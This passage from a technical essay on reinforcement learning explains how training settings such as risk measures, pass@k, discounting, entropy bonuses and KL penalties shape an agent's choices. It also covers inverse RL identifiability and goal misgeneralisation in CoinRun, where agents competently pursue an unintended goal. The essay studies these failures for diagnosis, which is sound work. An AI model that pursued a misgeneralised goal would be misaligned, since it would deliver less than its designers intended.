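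This method would choose the wrong action even with perfect knowledge of the environment, unlimited computation and an arbitrarily fine grid of levels, whereas GCVaR fails for lack of useful experience. The wrong choice is an error in the algorithm, though an observer who knew that the designers had used CVaR might excuse it as risk aversion. Methods that store the reward so far, instead of the level, are not affected.

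### Training for the best of several attempts

A designer can also make an agent prefer risk. Rigter notes that this may help exploration. It also suits language models when a program can check their answers, because a user can then sample several attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, called *pass@k*, is

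1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can optimise pass@k directly by scoring a group of k answers by its best member. A correct answer then improves the group's score only if all the others are wrong. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the expected score for k = 8 rises at a rate of 8(1 − p)⁷ as p increases. This rate is 7.5 for a question the model gets right 1% of the time, 3.8 at 10% and only 0.06 at 50%. In ordinary training for accuracy, the rate is always 1. The pass@8 objective therefore shifts training effort from questions the model often gets right to those it rarely does.

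For a single question, both objectives have the same best policy, because pass@k always rises with p. They conflict when the same policy has to answer several questions. Suppose a model can't distinguish between two kinds of question, and method A solves only the first kind, which makes up 60% of the questions, while method B solves only the other 40%. The table compares the best policies for three objectives, each averaged over the questions. The risk-seeking objective scores each question by (1/θ)·log(average of exp(θR)) with θ = 5, which is exponential utility with the signs reversed.

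| Objective | Share of attempts using method A | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Risk-seeking exponential utility | 60% | 52% | 99.3% |
| Pass@8 | 51% | 50% | 99.6% |

The model trained for pass@8 is almost 10 percentage points less accurate on a single attempt, but it is nearly certain to solve the question within eight. Someone who tested it with one attempt per question would see it often use the less promising method for no apparent reason. With eight attempts and a reliable checker, the model trained for accuracy looks worse because it repeats the same mistake eight times.

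Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes the opposite trade-off, as in the previous section's two-question example, where a pass@8 objective would favour the original model.

A model trained on the best of a group of attempts can also stop improving. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight contains a right answer. The model learns nothing from the other groups, much as GCVaR learned nothing from a batch whose worst episodes all returned −32.

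The lost accuracy can sometimes be recovered. In the example with two methods, the model trained for pass@8 still uses method A slightly more often than B. An engineer who needs only one attempt can make it always use the more probable method, which restores the 60%. This may work less well in a real model, because the choice of method is spread over many tokens, and picking the most probable token at each point might not lead to the most probable method.

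## Telling these effects from a wrong goal or failed learning

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a warehouse and loses 1 point per move. The direct route takes 10 moves, eight of them beside an open stairwell. On 2% of trips by this route, a passing trolley knocks the robot down the stairs, and it loses another 100 points. A detour through a wide hall takes 16 moves and has no such danger. The direct route has the better average return, −12 against −16, but the trained robot usually takes the detour.

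Any of the training settings could explain why the robot takes the detour. If it trained with ε = 0.1 and a quarter of random moves beside the stairwell send it down the stairs, the chance of a fall rises to about 20% and the direct route averages −30. Under CVaR at level 0.05, the direct route scores −50. A heavy discount favours the detour because it shrinks the penalty for the extra moves, which come at the end, more than the penalty for a fall, which comes about halfway. An entropy bonus makes the hall attractive if three moves are equally good at every step there and only one is safe on the direct route. With a KL penalty, the robot may be copying a cautious reference policy that takes the direct route only 1% of the time.

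The reward might also subtract a point for every square beside the stairwell, which would lower the direct route's average to −20. Or the robot may have learned badly. If it tried the direct route only ten times in training, it had an 18% chance of falling at least once. After a fall, it would estimate the route at −20 or worse and might never try it again.

The table gives the point at which each cause makes the detour the favoured route, ignoring the time lost to random moves.

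| Explanation | When training favours the detour | Setting changed only at test time | Retrained with the setting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | ε above 0.02 | Detour stays, with fewer stray moves | Direct route |
| Discounting | γ below 0.86 | Detour stays | Direct route |
| Entropy bonus in the reward | α above 0.23 | Detour stays, with less wandering in the hall | Direct route |
| Risk aversion (CVaR) | q below 0.33 | Detour stays | Direct route |
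| KL penalty | β above 0.87 | Detour stays | Direct route |
| Reward that charges for nearness | Even with all settings removed | Detour stays | Detour stays until the reward changes |
| Poor learning | Depends on chance | Detour stays | Routes differ between runs with the same settings |

Changing a setting at test time rarely helps to tell these explanations apart, because a finished policy keeps the behaviour it learned. Engineers have to retrain most agents to find out whether a setting matters. Agents that search while they act are an exception. Diplodocus, the *Diplomacy* agent, applies its KL penalty on every turn, so changing β can change its move without retraining.

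### Four checks and their limits

The easiest check is to re-score the finished policy under the training objective. For a robot trained with ε = 0.1, the detour scores −16 and the direct route −30, so the training objective favours the detour even though it earns less task reward. The score has to use the objective in the code, which can differ from the documented one, as with GRPO's division by answer length. A good score doesn't show that the policy is the best available. On ColourMatch, for example, the discounted agent scored below a rival even on discounted return.

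An engineer can also solve a small version of the task exactly, as in the table above. Because this involves no learning, it shows whether the settings alone can produce the behaviour. It can't show that they produced it in the full system, and the small version may leave out something important. For example, without the trolleys, the stairwell would pose no risk to a risk-averse robot that makes no random moves, and the calculation would wrongly rule out risk aversion.

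The strongest evidence comes from changing one setting and retraining several times with different random seeds, but changing only one can mislead when two settings act together. With ε = 0.015 and no risk aversion, the direct route averages about −15 and is still the better choice. With CVaR at level q = 0.6 and no random moves, it scores −13. With both settings, it scores −18 and the robot takes the detour. Removing either setting brings back the direct route, so either experiment alone seems to identify the whole cause. When both settings are strong, as at ε = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the robot still takes the detour after either one is removed, and someone who tested them separately could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

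Retraining also changes how well the agent learns. Plain PPO learned badly in the tasks with timers when the researchers removed the discount, so a worse route after such a change wouldn't show what the discount had been doing. A cleaner experiment for exploration noise is to keep the random moves but switch from Sarsa to Q-learning, which leaves those moves out of its targets.

The remaining check is to compare the agent with a rival policy on both the task reward and the training objective, as in the first section. The rival can be a hand-designed route, an earlier version of the agent or a policy produced by another algorithm. If the rival scores higher on both, learning failed, as it did in the CVaR agent's blindness to success. Failing to find a better rival is only weak evidence that learning succeeded, unless the task is small enough to solve exactly.

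These causes can also combine in one policy. On the cliff grid, the random moves justified part of Sarsa's detour, and poor learning caused the rest.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

An observer without the training code has to infer the agent's reward from its behaviour, which researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one.

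The detour is also optimal if the robot loses more than 300 points for a fall, or loses points for being near the stairs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward.

Watching the agent in several environments helps narrow down the possible explanations. Suppose the robot has trained on many maps and the observer watches it on maps with longer and longer detours. If the robot trained with ε = 0.1, it accepts detours of up to 30 moves. An observer who assumes that it maximises average return without random moves would infer a fall penalty of about 1,000 points, ten times the true one. If the robot trained with CVaR at level 0.05, it accepts detours of up to 50 moves, and the same observer would infer a penalty of 2,000 points.

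Testing on maps with more trolleys can reveal the second mistake. If a fall happens on 10% of trips, the direct route scores −110 for the risk-averse robot, because its worst 5% of trips all end in a fall. The same route scores −210 for a robot with a 2,000-point penalty for falling and no risk aversion, so only this second robot would take a detour of 150 moves.

This works because the observer is choosing between two specific explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about how the agent plans. They define a *planner* as a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. A planner and a reward fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

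Any policy is consistent with any reward, because some planner (a map from rewards to policies) produces that policy whatever the reward is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help identify the reward, because the planner can be wrong in a different way in each of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. One very simple pair combines a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. This pair fits every policy, so it explains nothing. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also preserves the fit. A robot that is good at avoiding falls behaves the same way as one that wants to fall but always picks the worst plan for doing so, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The argument depends on what counts as a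 reasonable language for measuring simplicity, which has no agreed definition, but the sign-reversal problem is hard to avoid in any ordinary choice of language.

Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about people, conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be inferred from behaviour. For a trained agent, the training code provides much of this information because it specifies the reward and most of what connects the reward to the policy, though how well the agent learned remains uncertain.

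### Assuming the wrong discount or the wrong randomness

Most IRL methods assume a particular link between reward and behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2022) call a *behavioural model* in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the observer assumes the model f but an agent with reward R follows g, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The model f is *robust* to this mistake if every such R′ is close enough to R for the observer's purpose.

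They study three common models. In the first, the agent always acts optimally. In the second, called *Boltzmann rationality*, it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(c·Q*(s, a)), where c is a constant and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the third, it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

If the value of c or the entropy weight α is wrong but the rest of the model is right, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. If the observer only wants to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the highest. A fully trained Q-learning agent with ε-greedy exploration meets this condition. Sarsa on the cliff grid doesn't, because its most probable action leads away from the shortest route. An agent trained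 with an entropy bonus can also fail the condition, since its most probable action may be one that leaves room for random choices. The model of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error.

Assuming the wrong discount is much more serious, as a small example adapted from the appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows. An agent can go straight to its destination for 1 point, or stop on the way and earn 0 points on the first step and 2 on the second. It trained at γ = 0.99 and makes the stop. An observer assumes γ = 0.9 and infers that the stop pays 18 points on the first step and −18 on the second.

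| Reward | Value of the stop at γ = 0.9 | Value of the stop at γ = 0.99 | Value of going straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0, then 2 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Inferred: 18, then −18 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, the two rewards are indistinguishable because the added 18 points cancel a loss of 20, which is discounted to 18. They don't cancel at the agent's real discount, where going straight is optimal under the inferred reward. Training a new agent on that reward at γ = 0.99 would produce the opposite behaviour.

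Reducing the error in γ doesn't remove the problem, because larger offsetting rewards can compensate for the reduction. Skalse and Abate show that for any error in γ, however small, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can reach about 0.5. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means that they rank all policies in opposite order. The only exceptions are environments in which actions don't affect what happens next. This result contradicts their earlier expectation, from 2022, that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

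The same holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions. An observer who overlooks an agent's forced random moves makes this kind of error, because those moves have the same effect as randomness in the environment. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so both average 1 point. If leftward moves have the same rewards with the signs reversed, both rewards favour going right on the slippery grid. Without the slipping, the first still favours right but the second favours left.

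These results describe the worst case. They rely on rewards that cancel almost exactly, such as 18 and −18, and an observer with good reason to expect simple rewards could rule many of them out. Better assumptions seem to help in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. It also refers to methods for agents that discount hyperbolically or are sensitive to risk.

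### A wrong goal that these settings don't explain

An agent can also learn to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, 10 points, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal.

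Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, using γ = 0.999 and an entropy-bonus weight of 0.01. They didn't vary these settings, but neither is likely to have caused the behaviour. Discounting favours reaching the coin sooner, and an entropy bonus might make the agent linger but gives it no reason to run to the far wall. In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. After training with few keys, they went on collecting all the keys even when there were far more than they needed, which delayed the last chests and so lowered their discounted return.

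Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

On the training levels, running right does as well as going for the coin on both criteria. On the new levels, a rival policy that goes for the coin does better on both, which would normally suggest failed learning. The agent did fail to learn the intended goal, but it kept its skill at running and jumping. The warehouse robot could have the same problem if the stairwell was always on its right in training and it learned to keep left. Moving the stairwell to the other side would reveal this, but retraining with a new ε or γ on the old maps might not.

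To distinguish a competent agent with the wrong goal from one that no longer acts competently, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations for a path through a 20-by-20 grid. The path came either from an agent heading for some square, with an unknown share of random moves, or from a "device" following a fixed rule based on what is directly in front of it. The probability of the agent explanation was 99.99% for paths to the wrong square and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

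Other work measures how strongly a system pursues a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many rewards that are zero almost everywhere, testing this on small decision problems. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on block-stacking tasks with the best it could do given its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses those abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds the best tower its measurements allow.

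This comparison helps separate lack of ability from lack of effort, but a score below 1 doesn't identify the cause. A language model trained with a strong KL penalty could be able to build a better tower and still copy the mediocre towers of its reference model. It would score low while following its training objective exactly.

### Can some objective excuse any behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an objective can always be invented for which a given policy is optimal. Explaining a policy by its training settings is therefore useful only if the settings come from the training records and the explanation could be proved wrong. If the robot's records show ε = 0.01, random moves alone can't explain its detour, because ε is below the threshold of 0.02. If they show ε = 0.1 and random moves explain the detour, the robot should change its route after retraining with ε below the threshold.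 If it still takes the detour and no other setting favours it, the training settings don't explain the behaviour.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a different approach to the same problem. Its measure can be limited to goals that depend only on the states the agent reaches, not on its actions. This rules out the trivial explanation that the agent's goal was to do exactly what it did.

A second objection is that a policy can satisfy its training objective and still be unacceptable. This is true and consistent with the four checks. The robot's route was optimal at ε = 0.1, but customers still wait longer for their parcels, and the designers who chose that setting are responsible for its effects.

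The diagnosis matters because the causes need different fixes. More training may correct a detour that comes from bad luck early on, but if the objective favours the detour, it will only make the robot take it more consistently. If the reward penalises being near the stairs, the reward needs to change. If the robot has learned to keep left, it needs training on more varied maps. The designers may also decide that the detour is correct. If a fall could injure someone on the stairs, the 100-point penalty in the task reward was too small.

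### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can usually run only the finished system. They can change its inputs and perhaps its sampling temperature, but they can't retrain it with a particular setting removed or re-score its behaviour under a training objective that the developer hasn't published.

Suppose outsiders find that the robot takes each route half the time. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's odds of taking the direct route are the reference policy's odds times exp(difference in reward / β). The designers could have rewarded the direct route by 4 points more than the other, while a penalty with β = 0.87 and a very cautious reference policy, which takes the direct route 1% of the time, kept the robot from taking it more often. The same behaviour would also result if the reference policy took each route half the time and the designers rewarded both routes equally.

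If the developer publishes the reference policy, outsiders can work out the difference in reward divided by the penalty strength β, assuming that training reached the optimum. They still can't tell a large reward difference with a strong penalty from a small difference with a weak one. They can also train their own small models under various settings to find possible causes of the behaviour, but this doesn't establish which one was responsible.

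Publishing the final settings may not be enough either, because engineers often change them during training by raising γ, lowering α or replacing the reference policy with a newer one. The walking robot kept doing the splits long after its entropy bonus had mostly gone, so someone who saw only the final value of α would have had little reason to suspect that the bonus was the cause.
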